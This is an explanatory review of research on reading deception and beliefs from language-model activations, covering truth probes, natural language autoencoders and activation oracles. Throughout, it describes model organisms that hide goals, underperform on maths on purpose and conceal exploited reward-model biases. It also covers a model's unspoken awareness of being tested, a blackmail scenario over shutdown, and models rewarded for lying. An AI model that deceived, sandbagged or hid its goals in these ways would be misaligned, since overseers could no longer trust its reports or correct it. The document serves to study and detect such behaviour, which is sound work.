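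Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on far more material. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model has reason to know is false. About three quarters of the transcripts take an existing conversation and add a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The first and second answers can each be honest or dishonest, which gives four combinations, so a probe can't succeed by treating every "yes" or every denial as a lie.

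They also used a richer "axial" probe, which is a small transformer, the type of network that language models are built on. It reads six layers at every token of the last exchange. On the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model it has 7.6 million parameters, compared with about 31,000 for six linear probes whose scores are averaged. To score a transcript, the researchers usually add a follow-up question and run the probe twice, once with the untruthful answer filled in and once with the truthful one. They subtract the truthful answer's score from the untruthful answer's, so that anything raising both equally, such as the subject of the conversation, cancels out.

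The researchers got their most striking result from a model organism they trained themselves. When one line of its prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer, it recommends renting computer chips from a fictional company called Bird Labs, and it denies having this goal. If that line instead places the user on the free tier, it behaves like the original model.

| Denials compared | AUROC |
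|---|---|
| The organism's false denial and another organism's true denial of the same goal | 0.995 |
| The organism's false denials of its own goal and true denials of other goals | 0.997 |
| The same two groups of questions, asked by a free-tier user | 0.745 |

A probe could succeed in the 99.5% comparison just by recognising which of the two models it is reading. This has happened with detectors that work from text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested one that caught 89% of deceptive answers when the honest answers came from a mixture of models, but 2% when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model.

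The second comparison rules this out, since one model gives all the answers. But the false denials are all about Bird Labs and the true ones are not, so the probe could be responding to the subject of the question. The free-tier result answers most of that objection. With the same model and questions, changing one line of the prompt cut the share of Bird Labs denials that the probe flagged from 94% to 2%. Since 0.745 is still well above 0.5, the subject of the question, or some trace of the training, must account for part of the separation.

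Results were weaker on the seven organisms that Hollinsworth and colleagues took from the earlier work. The axial probe's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.94. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, it caught between 5% and 50% of false denials.

A much simpler measure, which used no probe, did about as well. The researchers asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". This scored between 0.72 and 0.97 on the same seven organisms. A model can answer "Yes" every time and still give "No" a little more probability when it has lied. In this experiment, the probes therefore added little to the information in the model's output probabilities.

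The probe did worst, at 0.63, on the organism that gets maths questions wrong on purpose. Its score rose to 0.93 when the transcript showed the organism answering a maths question wrongly before the denial. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the model did not register its goal until it had seen an example. But the wrong answer also means that the denial contradicts something in the transcript, and the probe was trained on falsehoods of that kind.

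### Why the later probes did better

The two studies' results differ partly because they measure success differently. Cooney and colleagues emphasise balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. This depends on the threshold, which they set so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary conversations. A probe that catches 5% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers at that threshold has a balanced accuracy of (0.05 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.52, even if it usually gives lies higher scores than honest answers. The instruction-pair probe showed this pattern, with a balanced accuracy of 0.52 and an AUROC of 0.75. The earlier probes could therefore distinguish lies from honest answers, but only weakly.

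A real gap remains between the two studies when both use AUROC and similar model organisms. For this comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues ran their own probes without a follow-up question and used honest answers to control questions as the negative cases, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

| Probe | Median | Four organisms with hidden biases | One that fails at maths | Two with a hidden assumption about gender |
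|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie | 0.75 | about 0.74 | about 0.74 | about 0.83 |
| Linear, one layer, trained on FIBS | 0.74–0.86 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.60–0.79 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Axial, trained on FIBS | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The ranges in the middle row cover four layers. At the best layer, a simple probe trained on FIBS reached 0.86, which would leave a little under half of the gap to the richer probe. At the worst, it did no better than Did-You-Lie. The researchers chose the best layer using the test results, so 0.86 somewhat overstates the probe's performance. The training data may explain the rest of the gap, but so may the questions, the position of the reading or the choice of organisms (the earlier results also average over a second Qwen model). Nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

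The axial probe's extra complexity may matter less than the number of layers it reads. With the follow-up question added, averaging six linear probes gave a median AUROC of 0.90 over all eight organisms, compared with 0.91 for the axial probe. Reading several layers protects against choosing a bad one. The extra complexity did help in a test where agents secretly pursued a second task. On Kimi K3, the largest model tested, the axial probe scored 0.98 and the averaged linear probes scored 0.89.

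In that test, going from 39,000 transcripts to about 153,000 also raised the score of every type of probe on three large models, though usually by no more than 0.01. Variety mattered mainly when there was little data. With 6,000 transcripts, drawing them from many sources instead of one raised scores by up to 0.05, but with 39,000 it made almost no difference whether they came from 14 sources or 28. This may help explain why Hopkins and colleagues gained nothing from combining datasets, although they were retraining a model and using different kinds of lies.

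FIBS is consistent with the case for targeted probes. Natarajan and colleagues showed that no single direction learned from one pair of instructions works well across their ten datasets, and Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test that kind of probe. FIBS adds evidence that one detector can work in more situations if it learns from many situations and reads several layers. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their detector to find statements that the model has reason to believe are false, so it is not meant to detect deception that uses carefully chosen true statements.

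## Translating activations into text

Training a probe requires choosing a feature to look for, which is hard when nobody knows why a model is behaving strangely. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Researchers traced the problem with a tool that describes activations in English without being given a question.

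Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call the tool a natural language autoencoder (NLA). In a conversation where the model switched to Russian, the NLA's descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the switch. The user had mentioned vodka, but the references began before that, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. They probably wouldn't have thought to train a probe for "the user is really Russian".

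### A bottleneck made of words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The researchers record that model's activations at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. They insert these activations, a list of numbers h, into a fixed prompt where a word would normally go, and the verbaliser writes four or five short passages about them. The reconstructor reads only this text, z, and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activations. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* justifies using a reconstructor on the grounds that nobody can check directly whether a description of an activation is accurate, but comparing ĥ with h tests whether the description is enough to rebuild the activation.

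Training has two stages:

1. Warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists.
2. Reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes descriptions of new activations and earns more reward the smaller the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² is. Meanwhile the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to bring ĥ closer to h. A penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the warm-started verbaliser discourages it from drifting away from readable English.

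The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start alone typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the fully trained NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The text is a bottleneck because it is the reconstructor's only input. A description has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer, so the verbaliser can't copy everything the model has read. Unlike the information bottleneck, an NLA has no second variable, such as reward, to determine what to keep. Its target is the activation itself, so any detail that helps to identify the activation improves a description's score, whether or not that detail affects what the model does next.

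### What the descriptions reveal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs on five tasks where they could tell in advance what an activation should encode. For example, the descriptions revealed a user's gender or occupation when the conversation hinted at it. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the score of the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

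They point out that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tasks. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on standard tests, a model that read only the text did at least as well as earlier methods of putting activations into words. This comparison is the same as the raw-input control for probes. Because the text alone is enough to do well, such tests can't show whether the descriptions add anything to the transcript.

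Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book, and which of nine native languages an essay's writer spoke. The model received either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight of its activations on that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 question wordings they tried. Its activations apparently contained clues that it couldn't use when asked directly, although the verbaliser may have added some inferences of its own. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the descriptions would have been less useful to someone with access to a stronger model.

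A more practical test is an audit of a model organism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find the root cause of this behavior. It succeeded if its report established that the model had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon.

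Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data, but agents with a sparse autoencoder could not do so reliably. The agents with the autoencoder found features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected the biases. When agents could search all the training data, adding an NLA still raised their success rate. When they could search only the part containing the invented documents, they usually found those documents almost at once, and the NLA didn't help.

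The verbaliser started as a copy of the model organism, so it had learned about the Oxford study too. It might recognise chocolate in a recipe and fill in the rest from its training. An auditor would still find this useful, but it wouldn't show that the model was representing the study while writing the recipe. There is some evidence that the activations mattered. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models, consistent with earlier work that found reward-model features only near the middle of the network.

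### Unspoken awareness of being tested

During the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers tested whether the model would blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one transcript, the model decided against blackmail, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion of a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

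To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a language model grade the NLA's descriptions of them. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the work, the rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary use of Claude.

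The any-of-50 rule needs a comparison with ordinary use because a single wrongly flagged description is enough to flag a whole transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently of the others, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). In a sample of 50 real programming sessions, it flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

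No one can look up whether a model takes itself to be in a test. The researchers therefore checked whether the measure moved as expected when they changed the situation:

- They compared evaluations with real use, as above.
- They added a direction found by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a matched one that didn't. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction raised the measure and subtracting it lowered it.
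- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The check with the added direction is weaker evidence than the rewritten prompts, because it alters the same activations that the NLA describes. It shows that the NLA can detect a "test" direction when someone adds one. Rewriting the prompts changes only the model's input.

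Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that all three checks would give the same results if the activations encoded something else that differs between tests and real use, such as an artificial style or the format of a benchmark. The two flagged programming sessions fit this objection, since they were conversations about evaluations, not evaluations themselves. The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test it was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested, and the descriptions of even the tokens right next to such a remark showed no sign of awareness.

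### Invented details

Many of the specific claims in NLA descriptions are false. In the researchers' example of a couplet about a rabbit, the NLA quoted lines that appear nowhere in the prompt. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, but only 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Zhang and Turner give these figures in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, where they also tested whether training would correct an NLA that started out wrong. They had Claude write false statements for the warm start and compared the resulting NLA with an ordinary one for the same small Qwen model.

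| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in reconstruction but left almost every claim false. It also made the ordinary NLA less accurate. In another experiment, every description in the warm start ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." This sentence disappeared within 100 rounds of training. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the text can still help because it may stay close to the subject, and even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word correctly. When Zhang and Turner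 trained an NLA to write only the final paragraph, about the last token, it still reached an FVE of 0.67.

These NLAs were small and made far more errors than the one for Opus 4.6, so the exact percentages may not carry over. But the Opus 4.6 NLA also had a lower FVE, 0.61, which is further evidence that a higher FVE doesn't always mean fewer errors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that individual claims are unreliable. They advise looking for themes and for claims that recur at several tokens, which they found more likely to be true, and then testing the resulting hypothesis by another method. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, losing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than losing a false one, though the effect was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that they would expect this if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's subject. Deleting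 false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, and the rate of false claims did not fall during training.

Descriptions with many errors might still help a reader tell a true account from a false one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this with 96 conversations. A language model had to pick the true account of part of a conversation from a list. In one version of the test, the false accounts described different conversations, and in the second they were copies of the true account with one or two facts changed. The table gives the share of false accounts that ranked below the true one, where 0.5 is chance.

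| What the judge read | Against accounts of other conversations | Against altered accounts | Altered accounts, evidence from the wrong conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 |
| NLA description | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 |

The last column shows the judge's score from the list alone. With the description, the score rose by only 12% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, and by about 26% of the gap for a second model, Gemma. The descriptions were therefore good for identifying the conversation but helped little with its details.

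Bazzani and Mossing partly remedied this by rewarding claims that a language model could confirm from the text, and penalising those it could refute, for the last 50 rounds of training. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The method also can't correct claims about the model's own reasoning, because those can't be checked against the text.

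### A private code

The verbaliser and the reconstructor could also develop a code that people can't read. In early experiments without the warm start, some NLAs produced garbled text even as their FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished NLAs for a hidden code by shuffling the passages of each description, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was not relying much on exact wording or order.

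Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule out every code. For example, a verbaliser could write "rewarded" wherever it should write "penalised", and vice versa, and the reconstructor could swap the words back. The reconstruction would be just as good, but a person reading the text would get the opposite of the correct meaning. Such a swap could also survive paraphrase and translation. It seems unlikely in practice, since the warm start teaches both models ordinary English, but a high FVE is no evidence against it.

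Denamganaï tested for private conventions by having another NLA's reconstructor compare descriptions with the candidate accounts. If an NLA relied on such conventions, its own reconstructor should do better than the outside one. Qwen's did not, while Gemma's did better by 12 percentage points, but only when the true account kept its original wording. Both NLAs did poorly at telling true accounts from altered ones, so private conventions can't be the main reason for the poor performance.

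### Whether the model uses what the text describes

A description may allow accurate reconstruction without explaining anything. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description saying that a state is active on words like "sorry" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about "sorry", so the claim about softening bad news, which is what an auditor cares about, could be false without lowering the score.

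Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLA descriptions by intervening on the model's activations. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the NLA's description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations at the end of the first line. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the intervention worked only about half the time. It might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely.

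A second experiment avoids this problem. The model was supposed to give an odd number, but its prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text description of the model's activations and added the resulting difference to those activations. This produced more odd numbers than adding random vectors did. The edit did not favour odd numbers, so the model must have responded to something like the meaning of the change. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

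Like other tests that add a direction, these two experiments don't show that the model normally uses that direction. In the rhyme experiment, the researchers also tried replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyming plan. The layer chosen for Opus 4.6 may therefore have been the wrong one.

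In one case from the Opus 4.6 audit, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without comment. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and was relying on that. A separate method confirmed this. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, showed that the earlier answer contributed more to the output than the tool's result did.

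Descriptions can also omit a feature that the activations encode. Denamganaï gave Qwen and Gemma multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to one option, and also ran each question without the hint to see whether the hint had changed the answer. Linear probes at the token just before the answer could detect whether it had, with an AUROC of 0.72–0.73 for Qwen and 0.76–0.87 for Gemma. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. The test covered only one position in each prompt, so descriptions at other positions might mention it. Still, a feature's absence from a description is poor evidence that the model doesn't encode it.

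Bazzani and Mossing found that after about the first 100 rounds of training, descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer, although reconstruction kept improving. The verbaliser may have been replacing facts useful to an auditor with facts more useful for reconstruction.

### Asking about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that receives activations and answers questions about them. It falls between a probe and an NLA because the researcher still has to think of a question, but a new question needs no new labels or training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples, including questions with known answers and the task of predicting the text before or after an activation. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B, compared with 576 GPU-hours (16 GPUs for a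 day and a half) for an NLA on the larger Gemma-3-27B, not counting the NLA's warm start.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses such a question. The researchers give the oracle an activation and ask whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment". Because the oracle may favour whichever option comes last, they ask again with the options reversed. They then take the difference between the oracle's scores for the two words and average it across both orderings.

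Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their Opus 4.6 verbaliser further to make it an oracle, and found that simple rewording could shift its scores by 10% in either direction. The oracle also confidently made up answers. They argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an answer, because a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" already suggests an answer.

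In Denamganaï's test with altered accounts, an oracle's text closed 19% of the distance to a perfect score for Gemma, compared with 26% for the NLA. The logit lens, which treats an intermediate activation as if it came from the last layer and lists the words the model would predict from it, closed at most 7%. But the oracle was built to answer questions, and the test gave it only the request "Describe this text", without asking about the facts in dispute.

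An oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, as any reader of the transcript could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and tries to reduce it, along with other faults, by using better training conversations and activations from several layers and tokens. Bazzani and Mossing made a similar change to NLAs, combining many layers with a summary of earlier tokens. Together with the reward for true claims, this improved most of their scores, but the descriptions did not get better at revealing whether a hint had changed the model's answer.

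## When a decoded representation counts as a belief

Suppose a truth probe gives a high score while a language model processes the sentence "Tripoli is a city in Libya". It is natural to conclude that the model believes Tripoli is in Libya. But the step from "the probe reads P" to "the agent believes P" depends on several premises that people rarely state:

- The probe responds to truth, and not to some other property that the true statements in its training data shared.
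- The network worked out whether the statement is true, and the probe only read the result.
- The probe works on this statement in the same way as on the ones its designers tested.
- The network uses the result as a belief, that is, as a guide to how things are when it chooses what to do.
- There is one believer, so a reading from one conversation also holds in the next.

The fourth premise requires more than an effect on behaviour. Changing the Sokoban agent's map of arrows changes what the agent does, but the map represents the agent's own future moves, so it is closer to an intention than to a belief.

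### Four conditions

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree.

Accuracy means that the representation mostly marks true statements as true on subjects the model should know about. Beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well, and a representation that is usually wrong can't do that. People learning an unfamiliar language from its speakers similarly assume that the speakers are mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. The test needs statements that the model should know and whose truth is settled, which rules out most of economics and philosophy. A direction that only separates statements containing "not" from all others would fail, because about half of each group is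 true. The representation doesn't have to be accurate on every subject. The model organism that learned about an invented Oxford study, for example, could have false beliefs about that study and accurate ones about geography.

Coherence means that the representation gives the same score to statements with the same meaning, opposite scores to a statement and its negation, and sensible scores to combinations such as "A and B". If it marks "Seven is larger than two" as true and "Two is smaller than seven" as false, we have no good way to say what the model believes. Testing for coherence doesn't require knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model that gives "even" a probability of 0.9 should give "odd" 0.1.

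Uniformity means that the same way of decoding works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this condition on practical grounds, because researchers can check a probe only where they already know the answers but want to use it where they don't. If a model marked truth along one direction for cities and along the opposite direction for numbers, it would track the truth in both areas, but researchers couldn't interpret a reading taken in a third. They can test for uniformity by training a probe on some subjects and trying it on others.

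The last condition, use, requires the model to use the representation in the way a belief is used. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain why with an analogy in which someone forecasts share prices accurately by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own predictions. A probe could likewise extract accurate answers from a network even if those answers never affect what the network does.

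To test whether a model uses a representation, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest asking it whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. The researcher then pushes the model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation. Beliefs are harder to test this way than grammatical features, where the right output is obvious, because what a model does with a belief depends on its goals. A true belief can be just as useful to a model that is trying to deceive people as to one that is trying to inform them.

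### Two methods that failed on "not"

The conditions grew out of a failure in 2023, when Levinstein and Herrmann tested two recent methods for reading truth from the activations of LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta.

Azaria and Mitchell had developed the first method, which trains a small neural network on statements labelled true or false. The statements cover subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and the test uses a subject left out of training. This looks like a reasonable test of uniformity, and the probes did well on it. But almost none of the statements contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann added "not" to statements about science and about companies, and got these results across three layers:

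| Test statements | Science | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated, no negations in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, after training on the originals and on the other subject's negations | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Guessing would be right about half the time. On the negated science statements, the first probes did worse than guessing, roughly as if the word "not" had been missing. The second set of probes did little better than guessing, even though they had been trained on the original version of every test statement.

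The second method, contrast-consistent search, comes from Burns and colleagues and needs no labels. It takes pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to minimise the average of

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. However, a probe that outputs 1 for every statement without "not" and 0 for every statement with it has a loss of exactly zero, whether or not the statements are true.

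The trained probes came close to this solution. At the last layer, their average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones. Their accuracy ranged from 50% to 57% across training runs, and 50% is the lowest possible score because anyone can reverse a probe that does worse. Burns and colleagues had foreseen the problem and rescaled the activations to hide which statements were negated. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same, but their probes still separated affirmative statements from negated ones.

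Even a successful probe of this kind would not measure how confident the model is. Training pushes the probe towards certainty whatever the model's degree of belief, because outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001.

The results show that these probes were not reading truth, but LLaMA may still have had a representation of it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes later work by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, which found that a probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes a direction that separates true from false statements in general with another that depends on whether the statement contains a negation. Training on both affirmative and negated statements separates the two directions. The 550 or so negated statements that Levinstein and Herrmann added, all on one subject, may have been too few or too alike to do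 this.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) is the most direct test of the four conditions so far. Mendozza and Søgaard trained linear probes, with controls, on both the model's main stream of activations and single attention heads. Accuracy was strong in large models, but coherence was only moderate. Training on varied data gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects, and pushing activations along those directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. They conclude that the models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism.

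That is a clear improvement on 2023, but changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction. It is also hard to say how much coherence is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold, and they point out that people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

### Truth and the prescribed answer

Features other than the absence of "not" can also coincide with truth in a probe's training data. Researchers often train a truth probe on transcripts in which the model behaves well, then use it to catch the model lying. In those transcripts, the true answer is always also the answer the model is supposed to give, so the probe could be tracking either one.

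Jayabahu studies this with a small game. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| Secret bit | User | Prescribed answer | In the training data of an ally-only probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ally | 0 | yes |
| 1 | ally | 1 | yes |
| 0 | rival | 1 | no |
| 1 | rival | 0 | no |

In the first two rows, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are identical. A truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe trained on allies are therefore the same probe, because they are trained on the same activations with the same labels.

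It follows that their AUROCs on rivals must add up to 1. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the bit is 1, and s₀ its score on one where the bit is 0. Then

AUROC for truth = Pr(s₁ > s₀) + ½ Pr(s₁ = s₀),

AUROC for the prescribed answer = Pr(s₀ > s₁) + ½ Pr(s₁ = s₀).

The second line swaps s₀ and s₁ because the prescribed answer to a rival is 1 exactly when the bit is 0. Together the two lines cover every case once. If a truth probe scores 0.1 on rivals, it scores 0.9 on them as a detector of the prescribed answer.

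A very low score on deceptive cases can look like evidence that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. To test this, Jayabahu trained a second set of truth probes on allies and rivals together, where the two labels differ. In the main experiments, the models answered with letters whose meaning changed on every trial, so the answer was not tied to a particular letter. The table gives AUROCs for the secret bit on rival trials at the last layer.

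| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 14B, instructed to deceive | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, rewarded, with different training settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

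In the first three rows, the truth could still be decoded, but the ally-only probe almost always gave its opposite. The last two models gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-only probes mostly matched the truth. The training labels therefore don't determine which of the two features a probe will track. The layer also matters, because in the models Jayabahu plots whose probes end up reversed, the ally-only probe decoded the truth perfectly at some earlier layers.

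The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples as the first, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. This doesn't affect the conclusion that the bit was still decodable.

Retraining a probe for each new condition can create a similar illusion. Jayabahu gave Llama 8B 15 differently worded instructions for a simpler version of the game. Ally-only probes retrained for each of 14 wordings had AUROCs on rivals from 0.080 to 1.000, which might suggest that some wordings reversed the model's representation of truth. But a single probe, trained on the remaining wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same 14. For one wording, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials. Both were right about every ally in the test set, so the usual check on held-out honest examples could not have distinguished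 them.

Freezing a probe isn't always better than retraining it. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on both kinds of user to a game where the model had to infer the bit, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on one model, while retrained probes reached 1.000. Reporting scores for both frozen and retrained probes seems safest.

Probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions can have a milder form of the problem. With equal numbers of each instruction, the instruction label matches whether the model actually lied in a fraction

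½ [(1 − d_h) + d_d]

of cases, where d_h and d_d are the rates of lying under the honest and the deceptive instruction. If a model lies 5% of the time under the first and 80% under the second, the match is 87.5%. If it always obeys, the match is perfect, and no score on those data can tell a lie detector from an instruction detector.

Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused the poor scores in other studies, such as the 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues found for lies told under pressure. But researchers now need to rule out aliasing before concluding that a model has hidden what it knows. Doing so requires labelled examples of deception, which may not exist for a model that has never been caught deceiving.

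### Decodable, but not yet a belief

An AUROC of 1.000 for the secret bit doesn't show that the model has a belief, as Jayabahu notes, because the prompt states the bit and the probe may only be reading a copy of the input. In another version, the model has to infer the bit, for example from the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them. A probe on Gemma 9B then stayed at chance up to layer 16 before rising to 1.000, whereas the stated bit was readable by layer 4. This delay suggests that the model worked out the answer. But none of the models reliably deceived rivals in this version, so the clearest evidence of inference and the clearest evidence of deception come from different experiments.

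The condition that the model uses the representation is less well supported. Adding the direction from the more accurate probe to the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In the Gemma model that had only been told to deceive, Jayabahu measured how often it answered rivals truthfully when the bit was 1. The more accurate probe's direction moved this rate between 37% and 52%, a smaller effect than that of the ally-only direction, which moved it between 16% and 93%. These tests added the same amount on every trial, so they can't distinguish a change in what the model takes the bit to be from a general push towards one answer.

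### Three working criteria

Anyone who builds a lie detector has to decide what the model believes before training starts. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this explicitly for FIBS. They count a model as believing a statement if any one of these holds:

1. The context contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the output of a tool.
2. The model asserts the statement when asked neutrally, and denies it only when the context adds some pressure or incentive.
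3. The model has done well on training data that it could not have fitted without taking the statement to be true.

The first criterion is the easiest to apply at scale, and nearly all the labels in FIBS are based on it or on widely known facts. It is problematic when the model has reason to distrust the evidence. In the Opus 4.6 audit, for example, a rigged tool returned 492 when the answer was 491. If the tool's output counts as clear evidence, the model believed 492 and its correct answer was a knowing falsehood. But any one criterion is enough, so the model would also count as believing 491 because of its training in arithmetic. Hollinsworth and colleagues had another model check their labels and estimate that 0.74% were wrong, but that model used much the same definition of a falsehood, so the check can't reveal a fault in the definition.

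The answer-key test applies the second criterion. It uses a question only if the model gives the same answer ten times out of ten without the answer key. If the model switches when shown the key, the new answer counts as a falsehood. But an answer key is evidence as well as pressure, so a model that treats the key as reliable may have changed its belief. One follow-up question, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?", can't distinguish these cases, because the model should answer no whether it was persuaded or merely gave in.

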